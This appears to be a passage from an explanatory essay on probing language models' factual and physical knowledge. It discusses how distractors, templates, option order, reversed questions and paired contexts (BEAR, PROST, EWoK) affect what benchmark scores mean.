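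The two percentages are not quite comparable, because a model that guesses blindly still gets some items right from a closed set. Ploner and colleagues estimate that a model reduced to blind guessing would have shown a drop of about 90% with closed sets and almost 100% with the full vocabulary. This explains only a small part of the difference between the two percentages.

### What a score means without its distractors

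A closed answer set excludes irrelevant answers, but the score then depends on which wrong answers it includes and how many. On the BEAR relations with 60 options, GPT-2 large scored 20.1%. When *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* tested it on the same relations with only five options, it scored 49.0%.

The kind of distractor can matter even more. Suppose a model has learned that 100 people are Polish but nothing about where in Poland they were born. For each person, it gives every Polish city a probability of about 0.02, with small random differences, and every foreign city less than 0.0001. A tester asks where each person was born and offers four options, one of them the correct Polish city.

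| Distractors (invented example) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Lima, Osaka, Nairobi | 100% |
| Lima, Osaka, one other Polish city | 50% |
| Lima, two other Polish cities | 33% |
| Three other Polish cities | 25% |

The model, the people and the template are the same in every row, yet the score ranges from perfect to no better than guessing. The top row measures whether the model has learned the country, and the bottom row whether it has learned the city. It would be wrong to conclude that the model knows all of these birthplaces or that it knows none of them. Readers can interpret a score only if the tester also reports the distractors.

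Distractors in real tests can be even easier to reject than Lima. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, converted a quiz into multiple-choice questions by using answers from other questions as the wrong options. The wrong options for the first European country to abolish capital punishment were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". When they asked a language model for plausible alternatives, it gave Germany, Italy and Poland.

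Easy distractors can still give a reasonable picture of which models are improving. Hangya and colleagues followed eight small models through training and compared their scores on both versions of the test with their freely written answers. The correlation was 0.93 with plausible distractors and 0.86 with random ones.

BEAR's distractors lie between these extremes. They are the correct answers to other items in the same relation, so they are nearly always the right type, but nobody chose them to be close to the answer. They resemble the random options in Oji and colleagues' Persian test, which were much easier than that test's hard options. A longer list helps because it is more likely to include a close alternative by chance.

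### Searching for the hardest wrong answers

In *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors*, Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues (2025) make the choice of distractors part of the method. To find the probability of an answer, they add up the probabilities of all its names in Wikidata. They then check whether the right answer is more probable than each of n distractors. The strict score, Min@n, is 1 if the right answer beats all n and 0 otherwise. The lenient score, Avg@n, is the share it beats.

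A distractor must have the same type as the right answer, and Wikidata must not list it as correct. The researchers compared four ways of finding distractors:

- Random distractors can be anything of the right type.
- Semantic distractors share many Wikidata properties with the right answer.
- Temporal distractors were once correct, such as former presidents of the United States, with semantic ones added to complete the set.
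- Model-specific distractors are the wrong answers that the tested model itself finds most probable. A search program finds them by letting the model write only names of the right type.

The model-specific distractors were the hardest. On 1,000 facts, the first one beat the right answer about 60% of the time for Pythia 6.9B, a causal model from 2023. Adding more distractors, up to 100, made little difference, and the strict score levelled off at 0.35. This is expected, because a right answer that beats the wrong answer the model ranks highest should beat all the others too, so one distractor would be enough if the search always found that top-ranked wrong answer.

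Former answers also made effective distractors, though only about 1% of facts had any. On 1,000 facts that did, including them lowered the strict score with one distractor by 0.17 compared with using semantic distractors alone.

Choosing distractors this way has two drawbacks. Each model gets its own distractors, so the test differs between models (the other three methods avoid this). The researchers also assume that Wikidata lists every true fact. If it omits one, a model that has learned the missing fact may rank it highly, and the search will select a true answer as a distractor. The 60% may therefore include some correct answers.

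The same risk arises when language models write distractors. *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) reports that 5.1% of its own system's hard distractors were invalid, compared with 0.2% of the easy ones. Of GPT-4o's hard distractors, 16.9% were invalid when it had no examples to follow and 6.8% when it did.

### Agreement with people and robustness to errors

Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared their scores with human judgements of 210 facts from an earlier study, in which one group of people questioned GPT-2 XL in their own words and another group rated its answers. The table shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings of the facts agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

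| Method | Kendall's τ with human judgement |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 judging the model's written answers | 0.293 |
| Model-specific distractors | 0.282 |
| Probability of the right answer, no distractors | 0.262 |
| Temporal and semantic distractors | 0.242 |
| Random distractors | 0.225 |
| Right answer among the top predictions | 0.185 |

All these correlations are weak. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.282 means the two rankings agree on about 64% of the pairs of facts, compared with 50% by chance. The human raters also agreed with each other only moderately. Harder distractors matched human judgement better than random ones, but the differences are small for a sample of 210 facts. The plain probability of the right answer also did better than three of the other methods.

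The case for distractors is stronger when a template produces bad grammar. For example, "[X] is located in the [Y]" is grammatical when [Y] is "United States" but not when it is "Japan". An expert who was told to be as critical as possible found at least one small error in 45.5% of 77 sentences made from templates. The researchers then scored 32 of the flawed sentences before and after correction. The rank correlation (τ) between the two sets of scores was 0.92 with model-specific distractors, 0.63 with the plain probability and 0.58 with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

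A likely reason is that a grammatical error lowers the probability of the right and wrong answers together, so their ranking stays the same. Other changes of wording could still affect a test's results. The experiment only corrected small mistakes and did not test different phrasings, such as the one that cut BERT-base's score on capitals to 20%.

### Template-made and naturally occurring sentences

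Even grammatical templates might understate what a model has learned. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested 16 masked models on ten datasets, four made from templates and six from ordinary text. Two pairs of datasets cover the same facts from LAMA, with one dataset in each pair using templates and the other using Wikipedia sentences.

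The models did much better on the Wikipedia sentences. Average accuracy rose from 2.5% to 9.4% for births and deaths, and from 11% to 21% for T-REx. BERT-large had the largest gain on T-REx, from 30% to either 56% or 72% (the paper's results table and text give different figures).

Rankings changed too, though mostly among weak models. BERT-large came first on both versions of both datasets. Bioformer, a biomedical model, fell from 7th place on the natural sentences about births and deaths to 15th on the templates. This drop means little, because its accuracy on the templates was only 0.1% and several other models were also below 1%.

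Every model also gave the same few answers to more of the items when the researchers converted the natural sentences to templates. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the frame itself makes some answers more likely, since a template uses the same frame every time.

Shaier and colleagues conclude that natural sentences measure a model's knowledge better because they give a higher lower bound on it. But natural sentences also contain more clues. The template version of one item is "Tasos Neroutsos (born ___)", while the natural one says that Neroutsos was born in Athens to a wealthy family. More seriously, BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so its training data may include the exact test sentence, and a right answer could come from remembering the wording.

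The researchers avoided this second problem in a new biomedical dataset. They took 88,666 sentences from PubMed abstracts that appeared after the models' training, and masked the name of a gene or chemical in each. The models' average accuracy was 12% for genes and 18% for chemicals. On two biomedical datasets made from templates, it was 0.2% and 1.1%. Memory of the exact sentences cannot explain this gap, but the datasets test different facts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of templates.

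### Varying syntax and content separately

A natural sentence differs from a template in both its grammar and the information it contains. *Dissecting Paraphrases* (Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) separates these two differences with ConPare-LAMA, a set of 34 million prompts for 60 relations from LAMA.

Each set of prompts begins with a plain sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". The researchers then add the type of the subject, the type of the answer, or both. They do this with either a clause ("Paris is a city and is the capital of ___") or an appositive, a noun phrase placed next to the name ("The city Paris is the capital of ___"). A clause giving the answer's type comes at the end, as in "which is a country". The clause and appositive versions have the same content, so comparing them shows the effect of syntax.

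The table shows accuracy on the T-REx facts. Luke is a variant of RoBERTa with extra training on names.

| Added information | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | Luke-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Type of subject, as a clause | 33.6% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| Type of subject, as an appositive | 32.1% | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Type of answer, as a clause | 36.5% | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| Type of answer, as an appositive | 26.3% | 25.7% | 23.4% |

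When the extra information was about the subject, syntax changed scores by at most 2 points. When it was about the answer, the models scored 8 to 11 points higher with clauses than with appositives, and BERT did worse with the appositive than with no extra information. Linzbach and colleagues suggest that an appositive near the blank separates the blank from the words that express the relation. Appositives also made the models less consistent. RoBERTa got 6,105 facts right with the plain sentence. It got 80% of those right in all three versions expanded with clauses, but only 54% in all three expanded with appositives.

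The gains over the plain sentence are probably overstated. For an average relation, Wikidata offers about 12 descriptions of the subject's type and 8 of the answer's type, and for each item the researchers used whichever gave the right answer the highest probability. They made no such selection for the plain sentence. The comparison between clauses and appositives is fairer because both benefited from the selection.

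All three models also had to pick a one-token answer from an open vocabulary, so telling them that the answer is a country rules out most of the alternatives. In BEAR the options are already limited to countries, so the same clause should help less.

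## PROST: physical objects, option order and reversed questions

LAMA and BEAR ask about facts that documents state, such as where a person was born. Few documents state that a glass breaks more easily than a pillow, because readers already know it. Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette, Cory Paik and colleagues built *PROST* to test whether models had learned such things from text. They expected the models to fail, because children learn how objects behave by handling them, often before they can talk. In one item, someone drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen from a balcony, and the model has to complete "The ___ is the most likely to break".

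As controls, PROST lists the objects in every possible order and reverses each question about objects, so that some items ask which object is the least likely to break.

### How the items are built

The 14 templates cover ten concepts. Two are about direction, such as which way a person walking west is going after a left turn. Six are about mass, height and circumference, with two for each. The remaining six are about affordances, meaning what can happen to an object or on it: whether people can stack, roll or grasp it, whether it breaks, and whether things slide or bounce on it.

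For each of the three attributes, the researchers chose six objects with an obvious order. The objects for mass, from lightest to heaviest, are a leaf, a coin, an egg, an apple, a brick and a microwave. Each item offers four of the six, which can be chosen and ordered in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 ways. Each ordered list appears with two opposite superlatives, which makes 720 items per template. In one template, four objects hit four hockey pucks at the same speed, and the model has to pick the object whose puck slides the longest (or shortest) distance.

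For each affordance, the researchers chose five objects that have it and five that do not. Each item lists one object from one group (5 choices) and three from the other, with their order counted (5 × 4 × 3 = 60 choices). The single object can appear in any of four positions, and there are again two superlatives, so each template produces 5 × 60 × 4 × 2 = 2,400 items.

| Concepts | Templates | Items per template | Total items |
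|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 2 | 12 and 4 | 16 |
| Mass, height, circumference | 6 | 720 | 4,320 |
| Stacking, rolling, grasping, breaking, sliding, bouncing | 6 | 2,400 | 14,400 |
| All | 14 | | 18,736 |

Nine people checked the labels for the lists of objects, but not the finished questions. They agreed completely on how to order the objects by mass, height and circumference, and their agreement on the affordance groups was 94.6%. The researchers call the questions trivial for people, which is plausible for those about the glass and the pillow but less obvious for a question about a leaf hitting a hockey puck.

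Nearly all the objects are single tokens for the tested models. The researchers scored causal models on the whole sentence and masked models on the blank alone. They also tested T5, a Google model that reads a text with a gap and writes the missing part. T5 splits "ice" and "frost" into several tokens, so the researchers left the questions about sliding out of its results.

### What the two controls achieve

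Some models tend to pick an object because of its place in the list. If the correct object usually came last, a model that always picked the last one would get a high score. PROST puts each object in each place equally often, so this model scores exactly 25%. A model that picks at random would also score about 25%, and only separate scores for each position can distinguish the two.

A stricter method is to give credit only if the model picks the right object in every order. A model that chooses by position would then score zero. *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension* (2024) applied scoring of this kind to PIQA, a test of everyday physical tasks with two options per question. Xwin-LM 7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, scored 67.5% with ordinary scoring by option letter and 40.0% when it had to stay right as the options changed places. (A preference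 for certain letters may explain some of this, and the section on MMLU returns to that.)

Reversing the question controls for a model's bias towards particular objects, as the negated frame did in the first section's worked example. Each list of objects appears with both superlatives, so a model that picks "microwave" whenever it is an option is right about the longest distance but wrong about the shortest. Any method that ignores the superlative can therefore score at most 50% on mass, height or circumference, and a higher score on any of them means the model used the superlative in at least some items.

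### Results

The 13 pretrained models tested on all the items scored between 23.6% (the smallest GPT-2) and 31.8% (a version of ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT). The largest T5 scored 33.3% without the sliding items. Every model did worse than chance on at least one concept.

Direction had the highest average, about 46%, but on only 16 items. Mass came second with 36.5%, though a flaw in the test seems to have raised this score. One of the two mass templates puts two objects on a seesaw and asks which side goes up or down. The items released on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, offer four options for this template, but the text names only two of them, and one of those two is always right. A model that picks at random among the named objects would get 50% on the seesaw template and 25% on the other, which is about hockey pucks. That averages 37.5%, so the models'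 36.5% is no evidence that they had learned what objects weigh.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on where the right object appeared in the list. The table shows five of the seven model families, starting with the one whose accuracy varied most between positions. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 trained further on eight question-answering datasets.

| Model family | Right object first | Second | Third | Fourth |
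|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 52.4% | 21.1% | 1.9% | 35.2% |
| ALBERT | 32.5% | 25.8% | 9.7% | 44.2% |
| GPT-2 | 29.9% | 23.1% | 8.1% | 42.0% |
| UnifiedQA | 41.0% | 27.7% | 18.8% | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa | 39.0% | 28.7% | 11.2% | 30.0% |
| Average of all seven families | 35.7% | 25.0% | 9.0% | 40.0% |

T5 was right more than half the time when the correct object came first and almost never when it came third. Its average across the four positions, 27.7%, doesn't show this difference and is close to what blind guessing would give. It is unclear why every model family does so badly when the correct object comes third.

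Reversing the question changed a pretrained model's accuracy on a concept by 17.6 points on average. GPT-2 XL's accuracy changed most, by 30.6 points. The direction of the change varies, so Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report only its size.

The two versions of a question have equal numbers of items, so a reader can calculate both scores from their average and difference. RoBERTa-base had the highest average of any pretrained model on breaking, 45.0%, with a difference of 89.6 points, so it must have scored 89.8% on one version and 0.2% on the other. It almost always picked the same kind of object, either the fragile or the sturdy one, whether the question asked for the most or the least breakable. This could mean that it had learned to tell fragile objects from sturdy ones but did not use the superlative.

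A small difference can also result from choosing by position alone. A model that did this would make the same choices whether or not the question was reversed, so it would score 25.0% with a difference of 0.0 points. The two smallest T5 models had exactly these results on stacking.

A fixed preference for certain objects can also push a score below chance. The averages for sliding and bouncing were both 19.9%. Suppose a model ranks the ten surfaces for bouncing in a fixed order and always picks the highest-ranked one on offer. If hard and soft surfaces alternate in its ranking, it answers 30% of the items correctly in one version and 10% in the other, an average of 20%. A score below 25% on these items therefore doesn't have to mean that the model learned the physics backwards, since preferences unrelated to bouncing could also produce it.

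### The odd one out

The following analysis does not come from the paper. The argument about favourite objects works for mass, height and circumference, where the same four objects appear with both superlatives. But the affordance items, which make up 77% of the test, need different objects when the question is reversed. With one fragile object and three sturdy ones, the question of which is least likely to break would have three right answers, so the reversed version needs one sturdy object and three fragile ones.

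This means that the right answer is always the odd one out, in both versions:

| Question | Objects | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to break | glass, pillow, coin, pen | glass |
| Least likely to break | egg, pen, glass, bottle | pen |
| Easiest to roll | apple, microwave, mirror, block | apple |
| Hardest to roll | apple, microwave, can, ball | microwave |

A model can get every affordance item right by sorting the four objects into two groups and picking the one that stands alone, without using the words "most" or "least". With blind guesses on the other four concepts, it would average 70% on PROST. Reversing the question does not expose this method, because it works equally well on both versions, and the high, equal scores would make the model look robust.

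For some affordances, the model may not need to know the property being tested. In PROST, the objects that people cannot easily grasp in a pile are flour, rice, salt, snow and sugar. If the options are flour, rice, sugar and books, "books" is the odd one out because the others are ingredients. A model could pick it from similarity between words, without having learned which objects are easy to grasp.

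The paper's printed list of templates seems to mix up two rows, so it is not a reliable guide to this point. The question in the row for grasping is which pile is the most likely to break, while the options in the row for breaking are the graspable objects. In another dataset's copy of the grasping items, the question is which pile is the easiest or hardest to move, as one would expect. According to a note under the paper's list, the numbers of objects with and without the property swap when the superlative changes, and the released data match this. In the rows on rolling that Hugging Face displays, questions with an apple and three objects that do not roll always use "easiest", and questions with a block and three objects that roll always use "hardest". The rows on bouncing follow the same rule.

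The pretrained models of 2021 probably made little use of this shortcut. Their averages on the six affordances ranged from 19.9% to 27.4%, and RoBERTa-base scored 0.2% on one version of breaking, so it almost never picked the odd one out there. The flaw matters more for models with high scores. The largest UnifiedQA, with three billion parameters, scored 81.4% on breaking, with a difference of 13.4 points between the two versions, or about 88% on one and 75% on the other. These scores could come from knowing what breaks and understanding the question, or from finding the odd one out.

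The same model's 66.9% on circumference is better evidence because it exceeds the 50% limit for methods that ignore the superlative. To score that high, the model must have answered both questions correctly for at least a third of the ordered lists. The model must have used some information about object sizes as well as the difference between "longest" and "shortest".

A tester could repair the affordance items by asking about two properties of the same four objects. PROST's lists allow this for some sets, such as a ball, a bottle, an egg and a mirror. The ball is the only one that does not count as breakable, and the mirror is the only one that does not roll. A model that picked whichever object seemed most unlike the others would give the same answer to both questions and get at least one wrong. This would catch a model that relies on general word similarity, but a model could still pass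 by finding the object that differs in the right property and ignoring the superlative. To rule that out, the tester needs objects that can be ranked, as they can be by mass, so that both superlatives have a single right answer for the same list.

### Can a model learn this from text?

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues concluded that larger models and more text would probably bring only marginal gains, and that models would need other kinds of experience to reason about objects as people do. They point out that the largest T5 was only slightly better than the smallest, scoring 6.3 points higher with 47 times as many parameters.

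UnifiedQA, which also trained only on text, complicates this. Its score rose from 26.6% for the smallest version to 46.7% for the largest, and those versions were the same sizes as the T5 models. Practice in answering questions made scores improve much more with size. One explanation is that the larger T5 models had already learned a lot about objects but could not apply it to these odd sentences, which would fit Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between performance and competence. Another is that the question-answering datasets, which include school science exams, taught UnifiedQA some of the physics.

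The researchers also trained the largest UnifiedQA model on PIQA's questions, and it got worse on PROST, although both test physical common sense. They suggest that the model learned the style of PIQA's questions more than the ideas behind them. It may also have adapted to choosing between two options, while PROST offers four.

The study also could not show that the models failed because they lacked experience of the world, since all of them had trained only on text. A fair test would compare two similar models, one of which had also trained on images or on actions in a simulated world. The researchers hoped that others would use PROST for such comparisons.

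*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model trained on text, answered 81.0% of PIQA's questions correctly without any training on that test. Blind guessing would give 50%, and people were still more than 10% better. The PROST researchers had objected, among other things, that models can pick up accidental patterns from PIQA's training questions. That objection does not apply to this result, though PIQA's wrong options could still contain cues.

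Progress on PROST itself was slower. *TEXT2AFFORD* (2024) reports that the instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 36%, less than the largest UnifiedQA model had scored three years earlier with fewer than half as many parameters. Further training on written questions about what people can do with objects raised Llama's score to 42%, with gains on five of the six affordances. This is another improvement from text alone, but it is modest, and part of it could come from practice with the question format.

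Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *NEWTON*, wrote 160,000 questions about the physical attributes of everyday objects. GPT-4, a stronger model, did well when a question described a practical situation, but it was less consistent than people when the question asked about the attributes directly. This is surprising because choosing an object for a task seems to depend on knowing its attributes. GPT-4 may have answered some of the practical questions by recalling similar situations from text. It can also process images, so its results don't clearly show what a model can learn from text alone.

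Exposure to images does not seem to be enough either. *DeepPHY* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on interactive physical puzzles. Most, especially those with public weights, did not beat the test's mock baseline, though o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 generally did. These puzzles also require planning, so a model could fail them even if it had learned how the objects behave.

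These results count against the strong claim that more text brings only marginal gains, but they don't show how much a model can learn from text, because the models tested were small. The largest model in the 2021 experiments had three billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B was small even for 2024.

Running the original PROST on a current model would not be a fair test. The items have the odd-one-out flaw, and they have been public since 2021. Hugging Face also hosts a collection that turns some of them into exercises for training models to follow instructions. A model trained on those exercises could recognise the questions, and it might also learn mistakes, because some of the answers are wrong. One exercise gives steel as the surface on which a rubber ball bounces the fewest times, although carpet is among the options. The PROST researchers warned that a model could easily succeed on the test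 after training on similar sentences. A fair test would need new objects and new wording, and researchers continue to write such tests. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), for example, evaluates whether models can work out an object's affordances from its physical properties.

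## EWoK: paired contexts and paired answers

PROST reversed its questions to control for models' bias toward certain answers, but for affordances it also had to change the objects. Anna Ivanova and colleagues avoided this in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* by keeping the possible answers the same and changing the situation described beforehand. Their test developed from a type of minimal pair that is older than language models.

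### From Winograd's sentences to EWoK

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave this example of an ambiguous pronoun: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. A program that always picks the councilmen is right about one sentence and wrong about the other. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test of machine intelligence made up of many such pairs.

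BLiMP applied the idea to grammar in 2020. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) credits it with establishing the format for English, using 67 kinds of contrast. Versions for other languages followed, including MultiBLiMP, which covers 101 languages but tests only whether verbs agree with their subjects.

COMPS, from 2023, tests knowledge about concepts instead of grammar. According to *Baby Scale* (2026), it tests whether a model applies the properties of a familiar category to an invented word. In a made-up example, a model should find "A dax has feathers" more probable after "A dax is a robin" than after "A dax is a trout". *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adds that COMPS tests whether unrelated concepts interfere. A tester could check this by mentioning a trout between the sentence about the robin and the one about feathers.

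*CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical constructions, explains that pairs of single sentences can show whether a model treats a sentence as natural, but not whether it has processed what the sentence means. To test meaning, a tester can describe a situation and see what the model then predicts, as EWoK does.

### Why grammar tests hold the message constant

The first section explained that a sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and its message. Hu and colleagues turned this into a formula:

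P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | message, g) · P(g | message) · P(message)

Here g records whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has one grammatical form, that errors are rare, and that they are about equally rare for all messages. For a grammatical sentence and a version of it with one error, the formula then reduces to

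log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(message) + log ε + constant

where ε is the small probability of an error. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message, so the difference reflects only the error.

If the two sentences carry different messages, the probabilities of the messages no longer cancel. To use invented numbers, say one message has a probability of one in a million, another has a probability of one in ten billion, and a grammatical error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable. The common message with an error then has a probability of one in a billion, ten times that of the rare message without one. A model might therefore reasonably prefer the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" to "Cordelia went to the store herself". Hu and colleagues warn that badly matched pairs like this one can make a model's grammar look worse than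 it is.

They tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the two sentences in a pair tended to have similar log-probabilities, and the correlation generally weakened as their meanings diverged. Without pairing, probability was a poor guide to grammar. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length and word frequency. In ordinary paired comparisons, the models were right about 80% of the time, though on a somewhat different set of sentences.

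Hu and colleagues see no reason to expect a single probability threshold to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because unpaired sentences also differ in their messages. Some critics had argued that such a threshold should exist if probability reveals anything about grammar.

A test of knowledge has to vary the message, because it tests differences in meaning. EWoK does this by changing only the text before the scored sentence, which stays the same.

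### Two contexts and two targets

Each EWoK item has two contexts and two target sentences, and each target is plausible after only one of the contexts. In one item, both contexts begin with a piano in front of Ali.

| Context | "The piano is right of Ali" | "The piano is left of Ali" |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. | plausible | implausible |
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right. | implausible | plausible |

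The model's score depends on two comparisons, one for each target. "The piano is right of Ali" should be more probable after Ali turns left than after Ali turns right, and "The piano is left of Ali" should be more probable after Ali turns right. A model gets full credit for an item if it gets both comparisons right and half credit if it gets only one right. Since the target comes after the context, a causal model has processed the whole context before it predicts the target.

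Comparing the same target across contexts removes its answer prior. The log-probability of a target after a context is the sum of two terms:

log P(target | context) = log P(target) + log [P(target | context) / P(target)]

The first term is the answer prior. The second, which can be called the support, is the amount by which the context raises or lowers it. If a tester compares the two targets after the same context, as in an ordinary cloze test, the result is

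difference in priors + difference in support

A strong enough prior can therefore determine the answer regardless of context. If the tester instead compares the log-probability of one target across the two contexts, log P(target) appears in both and cancels, leaving only the support from the right context minus the support from the wrong one.

### The glass and the pillow again

The result for the glass and the pillow in the first section depends on the choice of comparison. The object filled the blank and the rest of the sentence was the context, so the two frames correspond to EWoK's contexts.

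| Rule | Probabilities compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose within "broke" | glass 0.02, pillow 0.0005 | "glass", right |
| Choose within "did not break" | glass 0.015, pillow 0.0006 | "glass", wrong |
| Compare "glass" across frames | 0.02 with "broke", 0.015 with "did not break" | right |
| Compare "pillow" across frames | 0.0005 with "broke", 0.0006 with "did not break" | right |

The same model gets half credit when the tester compares the words within each frame, but full credit when the tester compares each word's probability across frames, because each word is more probable in the frame where it belongs.

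Comparing across frames does not remove every bias, because a frame can make both options less probable. Suppose that "did not break" also suits many other objects, such as phones, and that this lowers the probability of "pillow" to 0.0004. The comparison for "pillow" would then fail, and the model would earn only half credit. But the log-ratio of "glass" to "pillow" would still fall slightly when the frame changed, from 3.69 to 3.62. That shift, the measure from the first section, cancels any effect that a frame has on both options equally. Passing both EWoK comparisons guarantees this shift, but a model can show it and still fail one of them, so EWoK's full credit is stricter.

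To support a claim that a model will give the correct answer in a given situation, a tester should compare the options within that situation, since that is the choice the model faces in use. Comparing the same option across contexts is a fairer test of whether the model's expectations respond correctly to the situation. The two comparisons can give very different results. In the recent experiments with negation described earlier, adding "not" nearly always shifted the preference in the right direction, but often too little to change the answer. A high EWoK score therefore does not mean that a model would usually choose the right ending.

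### Results on EWoK

EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 domains, including social interactions, physical dynamics and spatial relations. The researchers began with pairs of opposed concepts, such as helping and hindering or left and right, and wrote templates with slots for people, objects and places. Filling these slots differently produces new versions of the test.

EWoK tested 20 models with public weights and 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The best scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people. A model whose expectations were unrelated to the contexts would get half of the comparisons right and score about 0.5. An average of 0.80 could mean full credit on as few as 60% of the items, with half credit on the rest, or as many as 80%, with no credit on the rest. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap does not describe current ones.

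The models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations, possibly because people write a lot about who helped or deceived whom but seldom say where a piano is after someone turns. The wording of the spatial items may also make them harder. In the piano item, the correct target for the context with "left" contains "right", so a model that tends to repeat words it has just read will be wrong in both comparisons.

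Changing only the fillers shifted a model's accuracy by up to 0.07, although a different name or object should not affect the answer. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore depend on which fillers the test used. The models also scored higher when Ivanova and colleagues compared probabilities than when they asked the models to judge the sentences in words. The section on MMLU discusses this difference.

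### What the pairing does not cancel

A model can answer some EWoK items correctly through word association. In an invented example, someone puts soup in either a freezer or an oven, and the targets are "The soup is cold" and "The soup is hot". Because "freezer" often appears near "cold" and "oven" near "hot", a model could pass both comparisons without having learned what a freezer does.

Subtraction of this kind cannot remove the effect of association. The answer prior cancels because it depends only on the target, whereas association links the target to a particular context, just as relevant knowledge does. The support term in the formula above is pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two pieces of text are associated. It measures how much the context changes the probability the model assigns to the target, whatever the reason for the change.

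Ivanova and colleagues found that length and word frequency were both related to performance. The target is the same in both comparisons, so these properties cannot make a model prefer one context to the other through their effect on the target's prior. But they can affect how difficult an item is, because a model may have learned less about rare words and a longer context contains more information to process. A difference in performance between two domains could therefore come partly from their wording.

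*Baby Scale* trained small models on the language that individual children heard, and kept a test item only if every token in it appeared at least once in the children's data. This rules out failures caused by words a model has never seen, but a word it has seen once is still much harder than one it has seen a thousand times.

### The bag-of-words check

To see how well simple association could do, Ivanova and colleagues tried a bag-of-words method, which ignores word order and measures how similar the words in each context are to those in the target. It scored 0.39, lower than the language models. If it had matched them, EWoK would have been a poor test of anything beyond association.

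One reason the method can score below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing, is that it often cannot distinguish between the contexts. For example, "Ali is taller than Bea" and "Bea is taller than Ali" contain the same words, so the method gives them equal similarity to any target. EWoK counts a comparison as correct only if the right context has a strictly higher score, so the method gets no credit for a tie, while random guessing would earn half credit on average.

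Ties alone could explain the result. If the contexts tied in 22% of the items and the method did no better than guessing on the rest, it would score 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.39. Misleading words could also lower the score, because in the piano item "turns left" is more similar to "left of Ali" than "turns right" is. The overall score doesn't distinguish these causes, but a tester could give half credit for ties and check whether the score rises to 0.5.

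The check shows that matching individual words does not solve EWoK. The language models may still have relied on association, because they also respond to word order and to associations between whole phrases. A better safeguard is to include more items in which the strongest association favors the wrong answer.

### People and models make similar choices

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, based their 433 prompts on EWoK's format but included many scenes in which an expected event does not happen. In one, a glass is on a table and Ali bumps the lamp. The reader must choose between "breaks" and the intended answer, "doesn't break". In half of the design, the reader chooses the outcome, and in the other half, the reader is given the outcome and chooses its cause.

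Unlike EWoK, this study had participants and models choose between two options for one scene, so a prior preference for an option does not cancel out. It tested 46 models and 142 people recruited online. For the models with public weights, it measured how far the right option's score exceeded the wrong one's, and for the four closed or remotely accessed models, it checked the written answer.

People were right 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the other models, did about as well as people. The table shows people's results for eight of the 11 categories.

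| Type of scene | Example, with the intended answer in italics | People |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | Ali pours water in a cup. The cup is *wet*. | 92% |
| An action leaves the state unchanged | Ali fills the sink. The empty glass on the table is *dry*. | 79% |
| An action moves something | Ali tilts the table. The ball on it *rolls*. | 88% |
| An action leaves a position unchanged | Ali is behind a statue and turns around. Ali is *behind* it. | 70% |
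| Direction from Ali's viewpoint, distant place | Chicago is behind Ali, who turns around. It is *in front of* Ali. | 75% |
| Direction from Ali's viewpoint, nearby object | A painting is behind Ali, who turns around. It is *in front of* Ali. | 67% |
| Compass direction, distant place | Milwaukee is north of Ali, who turns around. It is *north* of Ali. | 64% |
| Compass direction, nearby object | A painting is north of Ali, who turns around. It is *north* of Ali. | 58% |

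Models tended to be less accurate in the same categories as people. Gemma 4 12B's choices matched people's best, and its accuracy across categories and question types had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, although it was right only 61% of the time. Across the models with public weights, the match between models and people on individual items remained after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were and the probability GPT-2 assigned to the text.

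The 71% is far below the 95% that people scored on EWoK, but the two groups did different tasks. EWoK's participants rated how much sense each combination of context and target made, whereas these participants had to pick one of two endings, often for a scene designed to suggest the wrong one. The gap therefore doesn't show that either group was unusually careless or careful. A human baseline depends on the format and items as much as a model's score does, so it is useful for comparison only if people and models take the same test under similar conditions.

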